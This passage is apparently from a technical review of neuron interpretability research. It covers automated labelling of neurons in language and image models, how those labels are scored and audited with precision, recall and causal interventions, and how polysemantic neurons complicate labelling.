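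The improvement shrinks as the number of attempts grows. Choi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, write 50 labels for each of 2,000 neurons, then trained it on the best ones. The original model would have needed about 150 attempts per neuron to match what the trained one achieved in 50. They also trained an explainer with only 8 billion parameters, which scored slightly higher than the trained GPT-4o-mini. The published database still uses labels from the trained GPT-4o-mini because it was faster to run at scale. It made 25 attempts for each neuron and sign.

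Marking the active tokens worked better than OpenAI's format, where a number follows every token and breaks up the text. Asking the explainer to reason step by step lowered the scores, perhaps because it made the labels less varied.

Scoring that many labels with a large model would have been too slow, so Choi and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model as the simulator. Writing the labels cost $15,951 and simulating the activations cost $5,174. Together, that is about $0.046 for each of the 458,752 neurons. This covers both signs and all 50 attempts, but not running Llama on the probe dataset to find the top examples.

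For comparison, an expert labelled 100 neurons by hand. Choi and colleagues chose this person, one of the researchers, for having the best scores of the four people they tried. The expert could see each draft's score and revise it, and wrote about three drafts per neuron, taking 3.6 minutes in total for each neuron. On text not used to choose the labels, the automatic labels averaged 0.61 and the human labels 0.55. The automatic label scored higher for 75 of the 100 neurons.

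The simulator had learned from labels by a very similar explainer, so it may have favoured the automatic labels. Choi and colleagues therefore scored both sets again with a larger Llama model that had no special training for the task. The averages fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the other set, and the automatic labels scored higher on 65 neurons. This lead is modest, and the automatic labels were the best of 25 attempts rather than three. The same labels scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, so comparing their score with OpenAI's 0.151 is a poor way to judge how much better Transluce's labels are.

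Choi and colleagues warn that their simulator may have learned links between labels and activations that people wouldn't recognise, which would reward labels that are less clear to a human reader. They wrote and scored labels mostly using the top examples, but sometimes found that the behaviour they wanted to understand depended on weaker activations.

### Labels for what a neuron promotes

All the labels so far describe what activates a neuron but not how it affects the output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) therefore bases labels on a neuron's effect on the next token.

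At the end of the network, the model rescales the residual stream and multiplies it by a matrix *W* to get one score for each token in its vocabulary. We can apply this last step to a neuron's output weights *v* alone:

token scores = *W* · LayerNorm(*v*)

where LayerNorm is the rescaling. The tokens with the highest scores are those that the neuron directly promotes when its activation is positive, and those with the lowest scores are the ones it suppresses. Gur-Arieh and colleagues give the top and bottom 50 tokens to an explainer, which writes a label from them. This takes a single matrix multiplication per neuron and no search for top examples, but it works less well in early layers, perhaps because later layers can still transform what the neuron has written.

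They also measured the neuron's effect more directly, by forcing its activation to a high value on 32 short random texts and recording which tokens' scores changed most. Unlike the matrix multiplication, this includes effects that pass through later layers.

To compare these labels with ordinary ones, Gur-Arieh and colleagues used two tests:

- **Input test.** A language model writes five sentences that should activate the neuron according to the label, and five that should not. The label passes if the first five have a higher average activation.
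- **Output test.** The researchers force the neuron's activation up while the model writes, and do the same with two other neurons. A second language model has to pick out which of the three sets of texts matches the label. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

Transluce's labels passed the input test for 89.8% of the neurons in a sample from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, compared with 71.2% for labels from the matrix multiplication and 74% for labels from forcing the activation. The test is lenient, since any difference in the right direction counts. On the output test, the labels based on promoted tokens did better than Transluce's. But even the better methods reached success rates of only about 45 to 50% for neurons and other MLP features, so the effect of a single neuron is still hard to recognise in the text.

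Combining the evidence usually worked best. For one feature, the top examples were about business and competition, while the promoted tokens were about war. Both are needed to see that the model uses the feature for phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". Gur-Arieh and colleagues compared the two kinds of label by hand for 100 features that had passed both tests, all extracted from groups of neurons in another model, Gemma 2. The labels were similar in 41% of cases and had no clear relation in 13%. In the rest, one label was broader than the other or the two described different parts of a single function.

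Explainers now often get both kinds of evidence. In *Circuit Insights* (2025), the explainer sees the tokens that activate a neuron, those it promotes and those it suppresses, and must describe in a sentence or two what triggers the neuron and what it does next. The explainer may ignore lists that make no sense, because promoted tokens often include random ones. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, give GPT-5 mini five activating texts together with the most promoted and suppressed tokens. Labelling and grouping about 585 features this way costs around $0.60, or a tenth of a cent each. That is much cheaper than Transluce's labels, but each feature gets only one attempt, no simulator checks the result, and the activating texts come ready-made from Neuronpedia.

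In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) label groups of neurons that play a similar role in producing a particular answer. They label and score the input and output sides separately. For the input side, they mark the tokens that contributed to the activation rather than the tokens where it occurred. This matters because, beyond the first three layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the eight preceding tokens were not enough to account for a neuron's activation.

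For the output side, a simulator reads the label and predicts how much the group promotes or suppresses each possible next token. Arora and colleagues tested the labels on eight groups involved in answering a question about the capital of the state that contains Dallas. On the input side, an expert's labels scored 0.779 on average and the language model's scored 0.774. On the output side, the language model's labels scored 0.812 and the expert's 0.648, although the model had 20 attempts per group. Eight groups from one question are too few to show how well the method works in general.

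Another way to look past the top examples is to start from the neuron's weights. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) splits the weights into parts that each point to a small set of tokens, labels the parts, and merges these labels into one description. A language model compared these descriptions with Transluce's labels for 150 neurons. The new descriptions had their largest lead on examples ranked 100th to 500th by activation, where they won 63% to 69% of the comparisons. So labels written from the top examples become much less useful only a few hundred examples further down.

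### Cheaper scores and newer explainers

The 2023 score is still in use. *NeuronScope* (2026), a paper on neurons with several meanings, defines it the same way, and *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) has Gemini Flash predict activations from 0 to 10. The second paper attributes most of the variation in label scores to pipeline choices, which is another reason not to compare scores across studies.

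Predicting a number for every token is slow, so *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* introduced five scores that need less computation. In one, called detection, a language model reads the label and decides whether a text contains anything that fits it. In another, called fuzzing, the model sees a text with some tokens marked and decides whether those tokens fit the label.

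Chen found that fuzzing can be easy to pass without using the label. Neuronpedia stores fuzzing results for features of GPT-2 small, a smaller relative of GPT-2 XL. In 91% of the activating texts, the strongest activation is on the middle token. A rule that answers "yes" whenever the middle token is marked was right 97.9% of the time, averaged over texts with and without the feature, while the language models that read the labels were right 83.8% of the time. Chen had to reconstruct the marks from the program's code, and found no sign that the language models relied on the mark's position. Still, a fuzzing score of 84% is hard to treat as evidence for a label when a rule that ignores the label scores higher.

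Some newer explainers don't read any examples when they write a label. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) inserts the list of numbers that defines a feature into the explainer, as if it were a word in the prompt. The training still depends on the older method, because it uses labels written from activating texts and a simulator built the same way as Transluce's.

More capable explainers haven't settled how broad a label should be. Neuronpedia shows three labels for one feature of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote "scientific texts". OpenAI's o4-mini named a single protein complex, PRC2, and the chemical change it makes to the proteins that package DNA. GPT-5's label was specialised scientific jargon, especially from epigenetics and biochemistry. To decide between them, someone would have to test the feature on texts about physics and about biology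 unrelated to PRC2, and see where it stops responding.

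## How well do the labels predict what a neuron does?

An observational test of a label checks whether the neuron activates on inputs that fit the label and stays inactive on others. A causal test changes the neuron's activation and checks whether behaviour that depends on the labelled concept also changes. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied both tests to the labels GPT-4 wrote for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the highest-scoring labels led to many errors on the observational test. On the causal test, the labels were little help in finding the neurons that affect the model's behaviour.

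### Precision and recall of a label

Suppose a neuron has the label "days of the week" and we have 100 test sentences, 20 of which mention a day. The neuron activates on 24 sentences, and 12 of those mention a day.

- **Precision** is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron: 12/20 = 0.60.
- **Recall** is the share of inputs activating the neuron that fit the label: 12/24 = 0.50.

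The F1 score combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is about 0.55 here. Low precision usually means that the label is too broad, and low recall usually means that it leaves something out. Here, precision and recall measure how well the label predicts the neuron's activation. Studies that treat the neuron as a detector for a concept, as Gurnee and colleagues do, swap the two terms.

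Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, show with a small example why a label needs both. Six pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron activates on the dogs and the cat. Three possible labels get these scores:

| Label | Precision | Recall | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

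A label that is too broad, such as "animal", can still fit every picture that activates a neuron. Asking people whether a label fits the top examples therefore measures only recall, and only for the neuron's strongest activations. Most tests with human raters have worked this way, including the one for Network Dissection.

### The audit of OpenAI's labels

Huang and colleagues drew 300 neurons at random from about 1,700 whose labels had a score of at least 0.8. (OpenAI had put the number of such neurons at just over 1,000.) For each neuron they prepared two sets of sentences:

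1. **Sentences that fit the label.** GPT-3.5, an earlier model than GPT-4, listed 20 words or phrases that the label covers and put each into a sentence. These sentences show whether the neuron activates when it should.
2. **Sentences that activate the neuron.** The researchers searched a large collection of text for passages where the neuron is active, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the words that activated it fit the label.

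They checked the sentences by hand, judged over 95% of them valid, and removed the wrong and ambiguous ones.

The labels had an average precision of 0.64, recall of 0.50 and F1 of 0.56. So a neuron typically stayed inactive on about a third of the inputs its label covers, and about half of the inputs that activated it did not fit the label. Labels paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0.00, so the labels do contain information about their own neurons.

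Some errors are hard to guess from the labels. A neuron labelled "days of the week" activated for "Wednesday" but not "Thursday", and also activated in a sentence about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence. A neuron for colour words activated in a sentence about violet and pink but not for "magenta", and also activated in a sentence about opening a bakery.

The audit was strict in that it counted any activation above zero, so a weak response to an unrelated word lowered recall as much as a strong one.

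The results also depend on how the tester reads the label. Huang and colleagues quote the label "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves it unclear whether question marks count. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the vague phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a more formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for labels.

They also tested whether several neurons with similar labels predict a concept better than one. A simple classifier had an F1 of 0.60 using one neuron and 0.73 using 16 with similar labels. But it reached 0.69 using 16 random neurons from the same layer, so choosing the 16 neurons by label improved F1 by only 0.04.

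### Scores that miss a bad label

Huang and colleagues show that a label with a score above 0.8 can have a precision of only 0.5. Their example is an imaginary neuron that activates only on "2000" but has the label "years 2000 and 2001". If one excerpt in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that it appears in any of the five random excerpts used in OpenAI's score, so the label would almost always get a perfect score. A test that used both years equally often would reveal the mistake immediately.

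Oikarinen and colleagues tested whether 18 ways of scoring labels detect when a label is too narrow or too broad. They started with neurons whose concepts they knew and a dataset that marks which inputs contain each concept. They then either removed a random half of a concept's marks, which makes it too narrow, or added marks to random inputs until there were twice as many, which makes it too broad. A reliable score should fall in both cases.

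Only five of the 18 metrics passed, among them F1, IoU and ordinary correlation. Recall failed because it cannot decrease when a concept becomes broader. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the prediction is right, failed because most neurons are inactive on most inputs. If a neuron activates on one input in 1,000, a label that never predicts activation is right 99.9% of the time.

Correlation passed when the researchers sampled inputs at random, but it failed when half of the sample was top examples, as in OpenAI's main score. When the concept became too broad, the score fell for 99.9% of neurons with random sampling but for only 60% with the mixed sample. Having so many top examples makes correlation behave more like recall, and Oikarinen and colleagues say this is why OpenAI's best-scoring labels did so much worse in the audit. Transluce's scores also rely mostly on top examples, so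 they may well have the same problem.

Another common score compares the neuron's average activation on inputs that fit the label with its average on inputs that don't. This score tends to miss labels that are too narrow: when half the marks were missing, it fell for only 60% of neurons. Feldhus and Kopf classify the input test of Gur-Arieh and colleagues as this type, so the high pass rate of Transluce's labels is weak evidence that the labels cover everything the neurons respond to.

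The random changes are artificial, but Oikarinen and colleagues got almost the same results when they repeated the second check with real broader categories instead of random additions.

A good score can also come from something that accompanies the concept. Wilam (2026), in *Calibrated concept profiles*, addresses this problem in a model that writes code. To find neurons that respond to a "for" loop in Python, Wilam generates one set of prompts with such loops and another where "for" appears in a comment, a string or a different grammatical role. Both sets have a similar mix of other constructs in the surrounding code. Subtracting a neuron's average activation on the second set from its average on the first removes its response to the word alone.

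Wilam then shuffles which prompts belong to which set and repeats the calculation many times. The real result counts only if it exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones. A second batch of prompts, generated by the same rules, shows how much the result varies by chance. These checks show whether a difference between two neurons is larger than the noise, which a single score for each label doesn't show.

### Does changing the neuron change the behaviour?

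The causal test in the audit swaps activations between two inputs. GPT-2 XL completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers rerun it on this text, but give one neuron the activation it has on "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron represents the year, the model should answer 2001. They score the test by the share of such pairs in which the answer changes as expected.

Failure on one task doesn't refute a label, because the model may use the neuron in another. Huang and colleagues therefore wrote two tasks for each of several common concepts, including numbers, verbs and locations. About 80,000 of OpenAI's labels concern these concepts. In one task the model must name the capital of a country, and in another it must supply the right tense of a verb.

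They found no task where swapping a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way, so they also swapped groups. They selected the neurons in three ways:

- at random
- by the scores of labels that name the concept
- by how closely the neurons' activations followed the concept in the test inputs.

On most tasks, the groups chosen by label did no better than the random ones. Groups chosen by labels for numbers did somewhat better, but still much worse than those chosen by activation. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons whose activations tracked the concept most closely accounted for 80% of the effect. So activations on a well-chosen set of inputs helped find neurons that matter, but labels written from a few top examples did not.

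The swap is also a demanding test of a label such as "years". A neuron that signals only that a year is present would activate equally for 2023 and 2000, so swapping the two activations could not change the answer, even though the label would be right about when the neuron activates. A neuron that fails this test doesn't determine which year the model gives, but it might still help the model to answer with a year.

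More recent work has found small groups of neurons with a large effect on behaviour. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, studied how Llama 3.1 8B chooses between singular and plural verbs, such as "is" after "The parent" and "are" after "The parents". For each neuron, they multiplied the difference between its activations on the two texts by an estimate of how strongly the neuron affects the choice of verb. They kept the neurons with the largest products and fixed all the others at their average activations. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb, and ablating those neurons removed nearly all of it.

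Arora and colleagues chose neurons by their estimated effect, without labels, so the audit's failure to find influential neurons by their labels doesn't show that neurons are the wrong thing to study. The two results are hard to compare directly, though, because the models and tasks differ, and choosing between two verb forms is simpler than producing a particular year.

Even a large effect can be misleading. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, studied how a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, answered questions such as which of two cities is the capital of a country, and selected 12 of its neurons. Zeroing all 12 reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions.

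These neurons showed no sign of carrying information about a particular capital, although by the usual standards they would seem to. When Yavuz replaced their activations with those from other capital questions, the answer hardly changed. The activations were nearly the same for every question, typically differing by 0.12 from an average size of about 2.5, and the model depended on this steady output.

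In a second experiment, the replacement activations did carry information about the answer. Yavuz used questions that need two steps, such as going from *The Lion King* to its main character, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Copying 12 neurons' activations from the question about the main character made three small models prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases, while copying those of 12 random neurons never did. Part of the effect was disruption, since activations from an unrelated question also greatly reduced the preference for the right answer.

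In one of the models, four of the 12 neurons were enough to change the answer to the *Lion King* question, so the label "Simba neurons" may not suit all 12. In 17 of the 28 cases, two groups with no neuron in common could each change the answer on their own, so a neuron can help produce an answer without being necessary for it.

Few studies check labels by intervening on the model and observing its output. Feldhus and Kopf's survey lists only three, far fewer than use a simulator.

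### How much do the highest activations matter?

The labels in the audit came from top examples, so their low recall may be partly due to weaker activations that the explainer never saw. This would matter little if a neuron had most of its effect on the inputs that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, tested whether it does in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They set one neuron at a time to zero and measured how much the network's accuracy and its loss (a measure of error) changed on each of 50,000 pictures. They then ranked the pictures by the neuron's activation and added up the sizes of the changes, regardless of whether the neuron had helped or harmed the prediction.

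The average results for all layers are below. The last column divides the share of the effect by the share of pictures.

| Pictures with the highest activations | Share of all pictures | Share of the neuron's effect | Effect per picture, relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03% | 0.26% | 8.6 times |
| 100 | 0.2% | 1.5% | 7.6 times |
| 1,000 | 2% | 10% | 5.1 times |
| 5,000 | 10% | 31% | 3.1 times |
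| 25,000 | 50% | 77% | 1.5 times |

The captioning method MILAN describes each neuron from 15 pictures, which account for about 0.25% of the neuron's effect in this network. Even a perfect description of the top 100 pictures would leave out more than 98% of that effect.

The last column gives the best reason to start with the top examples. Someone with time to read only 15 pictures learns about more of the neuron's effect from the top 15 than from 15 random ones. In the network's last group of layers, a picture in the top 100 matters about ten times as much as an average picture, compared with only 1.6 times as much in the first layer. Top examples may also be easier to understand. Oikarinen and Weng cite earlier work which found that people can often make sense of a neuron's highest activations but soon struggle when they look at more of its range.

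The table doesn't show that the lower activations mean something different. If a bird neuron activates strongly on some birds and weakly on others, "bird" could describe the whole range. Oikarinen and Weng found a neuron that mostly fit this pattern, with different kinds of birds at different activation levels. But another neuron activated most strongly on snow and skiing and more weakly on dogs, and labels based on its top examples left out the dogs.

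Something similar seems to happen in language models. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) describes an experiment on Llama that blocked only the part of each neuron's activation range associated with one class of input. Accuracy on that class fell by 24 to 96 percentage points, depending on the class, and accuracy on the other classes fell by 13 to 28. The effects of the ranges are therefore partly separate, but far from completely.

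### Labels as weighted sums

To cover a neuron's whole range, Oikarinen and Weng describe it as a weighted sum of concepts. The predicted activation for a picture *x* is

*s*(*x*) = *w*₁ · *P*(concept 1 | *x*) + *w*₂ · *P*(concept 2 | *x*) + …

where each *P* is the probability that the concept is in the picture, and each weight *w* is how much that concept raises the activation. Suppose a neuron has the label "3 × snow + 1 × dog". A picture that almost certainly shows snow and no dog gets a prediction of about 3, while one with a dog on grass gets about 1. The label can therefore express that the neuron responds to both but more strongly to snow.

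The method takes the probabilities from human labels or from SigLIP, which matches pictures with text much as CLIP does. It first fits weights for a large set of concepts, using all the pictures set aside for fitting rather than just the top ones. It then builds a short label by adding one concept at a time, stopping at ten concepts or when another barely improves the predictions. This takes about four seconds per neuron.

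Oikarinen and Weng tested the labels on images not used to create them. In the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, the predicted activations had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real ones when the probabilities came from SigLIP. The correlation was 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels, 0.12 for Network Dissection's and 0.09 for MILAN's. The simulator that predicted the activations was a different SigLIP model, which could have biased the comparison towards the SigLIP-based labels, but those labels still scored highest with a simulator from outside the SigLIP family.

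They also adapted OpenAI's output-based score, which measures how much the network's loss changes when the predicted activations replace the real ones. The weighted sums scored 0.07 out of 1, more than three times the older labels' score but barely better than using the neuron's average activation. Covering the whole activation range clearly helps, but even these longer labels miss most of what the neuron contributes to the network.

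### What a partial label is good for

Labels made from a neuron's top examples work best on inputs like those examples. On the 100 strongest activations, labels based on top examples and the tokens that best match the neuron's weights nearly tied with the weight-based descriptions of Avrahamy and colleagues. The weight-based descriptions had a clear lead on weaker activations.

A partial label can still save work if someone tests it before relying on it. To find neurons that respond to days of the week, a researcher could search the labels for GPT-2 XL and run a few dozen test sentences for each match, so a wrong label would waste only a little time. Huang and colleagues criticise OpenAI's labels but also think they can be useful for exploring hypotheses. The greater risk is that the search misses relevant neurons. Someone looking for dog neurons in ResNet-50 would pass over the one labelled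 with snow and skiing, and testing the matches would not reveal the omission.

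## What happens when one neuron responds to several unrelated things?

A polysemantic neuron, such as the one in ResNet-50 that responds to both snow and dogs, has no single correct label. Sometimes its top examples are an obvious mixture, so the reader can see that it has more than one meaning. But sometimes they show only one of its meanings, so the neuron seems to have just one, and collecting more data can make this more likely.

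### Examples from real networks

According to *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (2026), Dreyer and colleagues found a ResNet-50 neuron that activates strongly on both lipstick and wild boars, and another that activates on hedge mazes and toy terriers. A third activates on clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. Clock faces and combination locks both have round dials with numbers, but the birds have no obvious connection to either.

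*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022) shows a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responds to dog noses and metal poles, and perhaps to boats. It shows another in the language model GPT-2 Medium that activates strongly on commas in lists, but also on adjectives such as "small" and "tired" and on prepositions such as "of" and "in".

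Gurnee and colleagues came across polysemantic neurons while looking for neurons that respond to a compound such as "prime factors" but not to "prime" or "factors" in other combinations. For each of 21 compounds, they found many neurons that seemed almost perfect. When they ran much more text through the models, the same neurons activated on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One neuron in the second layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model, responds to "prime factors" but also to "International Coven", presumably the start of "International Covenant".

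### How common are they?

Nobody has a reliable count of polysemantic neurons. Mu and Andreas looked only at the highest activations of 128 neurons in an image network and judged 31% to be polysemantic. La Rosa and colleagues also inspected 128 neurons by hand, but they labelled five ranges of activation for each one and put the figure at about 85%. They counted a neuron as polysemantic unless its labels for all five ranges were related, so each neuron had more chances to be counted. They warn that such judgements are subjective.

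*Neurons Speak in Ranges* counts polysemantic neurons differently. For each class of text in a dataset, it lists the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that activate most strongly, then counts a neuron as polysemantic if that neuron is on more than one list. For film reviews, which fall into two classes, the lists overlapped by more than 60%. But two random lists of this length would share about 30% of their neurons. A neuron that responds to actors' names could also be on both lists without having a second meaning.

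The number of meanings a neuron has also depends on how finely we divide the world into features. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that responds to cats and dogs. The neuron has one meaning if "mammal" counts as a feature and two if "cat" and "dog" count as separate features.

Words with several meanings add a further complication in language models. A neuron that activates on "bank" in texts about money and in texts about rivers looks polysemantic, but it may just respond to the word. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (Ait Hou and Hwa, 2026) tested this with 407 ambiguous words in nine language models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters. Two sentences that used the same word in different senses produced more similar activations than two sentences that used different words for the same thing.

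Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at neurons that a standard measure flags as polysemantic. About 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated such a neuron shared a word rather than containing different concepts. This figure covers only inputs with ambiguous words, so it doesn't mean that 57% of the flagged neurons have a single meaning. When they corrected the measure for GPT-2, about 10% of the flagged neurons no longer counted as polysemantic. They consider this correction cautious because it removes only the clearest cases.

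Showing that a neuron has only one meaning is just as hard. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that appear to respond to a single context, such as French text. Setting the French neuron to zero in Pythia-70M raised the model's prediction error on French by 8% and left other languages almost unaffected. But the neuron also activates on French names in other languages, so researchers have to decide whether those count as French. Ruling out a second meaning would then require searching billions of tokens, because a rare enough feature won't show up in random samples or averages.

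Automatic measures could at least make the counts consistent. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) describes one that splits a neuron's examples into two clusters and calculates how far apart their meanings are. Gupta and Kumar's *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions* (2025) sorts the 50 image patches that most activate a neuron into two to five clusters. It scores how well the clusters separate, how well they match the image classes, and how clearly each cluster matches one phrase. It then compares each score with chance and multiplies the results. In ResNet-50, neurons in the last group of layers scored higher than those in the group before it.

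The comparison with chance has a flaw, at least as Gupta and Kumar describe it. To estimate how well the patches would separate by chance, they apply the same rotation to every patch's list of numbers. This leaves the distances between patches unchanged, so the clusters stay intact and that part of the index doesn't distinguish real clusters from accidental ones. Both measures also start from a limited set of examples. If those examples all share one meaning, the neuron will seem to have no other.

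### Why training may produce them

The leading explanation is superposition, which forces features to share neurons. It leaves open how the network can still work when its neurons are ambiguous.

Black and colleagues give an example in which one neuron responds to cat ears, car wheels and clock faces, and another to dog noses, dumbbells and car wheels. Suppose each feature produces an activation of 1, and a ReLU neuron in the next layer adds the two activations and subtracts 1.5. A car wheel activates both neurons, so the later neuron outputs 2 − 1.5 = 0.5. A cat ear activates only one, which gives 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and ReLU turns this into 0. The later neuron detects car wheels, even though both of its inputs also respond to other things.

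The arrangement fails for a picture of a cat next to a dog. The ear and the nose activate one neuron each, and the later neuron again outputs 0.5, as if it had detected a wheel. Such errors reduce the network's performance only slightly if the features rarely occur together.

Gurnee and colleagues found this kind of sharing in a real language model, Pythia-1B. Three neurons in the same layer all respond to "social security", but each also responds to other phrases, sometimes more strongly. The sum of their activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else the researchers tested. Phrases suit superposition well because only one phrase of a given length can end at any token. Neurons in the first quarter of the layers also tend to have large input weights and strongly negative constants, as one would expect if the network uses thresholds to suppress interference.

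A neuron may take on several meanings even when the network has enough neurons for all its features. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* cites work by Lecomte and colleagues in which a neuron's random starting weights could cause this. Gupta and Kumar add that noise during training and certain penalties on the network's activity can have the same effect.

### How more data can hide a meaning

Imagine a neuron that responds to two unrelated features. Feature A occurs once in 10,000 tokens and produces an activation of 8. Feature B occurs once in 1,000 tokens and produces an activation of 5. The neuron is inactive on all other tokens. A researcher reads the top ten examples, however large the probe dataset is. On average, the researcher will find:

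| Tokens in the probe dataset | As in the dataset | Bs in the dataset | Top ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 10 | 1 A and 9 Bs |
| 50,000 | 5 | 50 | 5 As and 5 Bs |
| 100,000 | 10 | 100 | 10 As |
| 10 million | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 As |

With 10,000 tokens, the researcher would probably label the neuron "B" and dismiss the single A as an oddity. (The dataset also has a 37% chance of containing no A.) This label has perfect precision, and its recall is 0.91 because B accounts for 91% of the tokens that activate the neuron. With 10 million tokens, the researcher sees ten As and labels the neuron "A", which also has perfect precision but a recall of only 0.09. So with a fixed number of examples to read, a thousand times as much data has made the label much worse.

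Reading more examples doesn't help unless their number grows with the dataset. In 10 million tokens, the first B ranks 1,001st. Ten examples drawn at random from all the tokens that activate the neuron would include about nine Bs, regardless of the dataset's size, but might well miss A.

Real activations vary more than this, but if the activations for A and B were normally distributed around 8 and 5 with a standard deviation of 1, the top ten in 10 million tokens would still almost certainly all be As.

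Gurnee and colleagues first studied the Pythia-70M neuron that responds to "prime factors" using 300 million tokens, where it activated on many unrelated phrases. When they used 10 billion tokens from the same collection of text, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples had it activating on the letters "he" in German words that begin with "Schönhe". Someone who saw only those 20 examples might conclude that it detects a fragment of German. Researchers who studied the language model BERT call this kind of misleading clarity an interpretability illusion.

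### Labels for separate ranges of activation

The two features in the example produce different activations, so the researcher could find both by reading ten examples with activations near 8 and ten with activations near 5. La Rosa and colleagues do something similar for image networks, in a method called clustered compositional explanations:

1. **Find the ranges.** Collect all of a neuron's non-zero activations and sort them into five clusters of similar values. The lowest and highest value in each cluster are the limits of a range.
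2. **Mark the images.** For each range, mark the parts of the images where the activation falls within it.
3. **Label each range.** Find a formula of three concepts, joined by AND, OR or NOT, whose outlines overlap best with the marked parts.

Repeating the search for every range would normally take hours per neuron. La Rosa and colleagues therefore use the sizes and positions of the concepts' outlines to estimate the highest score each formula could reach, and skip formulas that can't have the best score. For a single range, this reduced the number of formulas they had to score in full from about 39,700 to 129 on average, and the time from about an hour to under two minutes.

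In ResNet-18, a smaller version of ResNet-50, the method gave one neuron's activation ranges the unrelated labels windmill, closet and amusement park. Another neuron responded to streets in every range, but in more specific settings as its activation increased. So a neuron with different labels for different ranges isn't always polysemantic.

Very weak activations may have no useful label. For 93% of neurons, the label for the lowest activation range was something like "black OR blue OR grey". The same was true for 37% of neurons in the second-lowest range, but for 1% or fewer in each of the top three. La Rosa and colleagues got the same kind of label from untrained networks, so they concluded that these weak activations don't represent a specific concept.

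These vague labels also inflate the method's results. The average IoU over all five ranges was 0.15, compared with 0.08 for the older formulas that cover only the highest activations. But the lowest range, where the labels are least meaningful, averaged 0.27, while the highest averaged only 0.09. The method's real advantage is showing what happens in the middle of a neuron's activation range.

Grouping examples by activation range can't separate two features that produce similar activations. If features A and B both produced an activation of 8, their examples would fall in the same range, and the researcher would need another way to tell them apart.

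### Clustering examples by what the neuron reads

Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, sorts examples by the information that made the neuron activate. For each example, Foote calculates a neuron embedding,

*e* = *h* ⊙ *w*

where *h* is the list of numbers that the neuron takes in, *w* is its list of input weights, and ⊙ means multiplying them entry by entry. These are the products that the neuron normally adds up. By keeping them separate, Foote has a record of which parts of the input contributed to the activation.

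Suppose a ReLU neuron has weights (2, 1, 0) and a constant of 0, and feature A and feature B give it these inputs:

| | Input *h* | Neuron embedding *e* | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0, 7) | (8, 0, 0) | 8 |
| B | (0, 5, 7) | (0, 5, 0) | 5 |

The inputs have a cosine similarity of 0.71 because both have a 7 in third place. Cosine similarity is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. The neuron's third weight is 0, so the 7 has no effect on its activation. The neuron embeddings leave out the 7, and the similarity between them is 0.

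Foote ran 10,000 web texts through GPT-2 small and kept up to 100 examples for each neuron, all with at least 75% of the neuron's highest known activation. A clustering program then merged the most similar examples into groups until the remaining groups were too far apart to merge. With neuron embeddings, the average distance within groups was 0.21 and the distance between groups was 0.73, compared with 0.31 and 0.63 with the unmultiplied inputs. Neuron embeddings gave tighter groups that were further apart, but this doesn't by itself show that people would divide the examples the same way.

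The groups in Foote's examples make sense. One neuron in the seventh layer had six groups, each with a recognisable theme, but two of them concerned numbers of events, so six groups are not necessarily six unrelated meanings. Foote suggests using the number of groups and the distances between examples as rough measures of polysemanticity. The distances are probably more informative because they show when groups are closely related.

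Another neuron had two meanings, one almost 50 times as common as the other. A person reading the examples would probably have stopped long before reaching the rare one. But Foote kept at most 100 examples per neuron, so the rare meaning can have appeared only about twice, and a slightly smaller sample could easily have missed it.

The 75% cutoff excludes other meanings. In the worked example, the highest activation is 8, so the cutoff is 6, and B's activation of 5 is too low. Clustering would then find one tight group of As, and the neuron would appear to have a single meaning.

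### Several labels for one neuron

Once the examples are in groups, a language model can label each group separately. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, do this in three steps:

1. **Sample strong examples.** Rank texts of 512 tokens by the neuron's average activation, and draw 1,000 of them from across the top 1%.
2. **Cluster them.** Use a separate model to represent the meaning of each text as a list of numbers, and sort the texts into five clusters.
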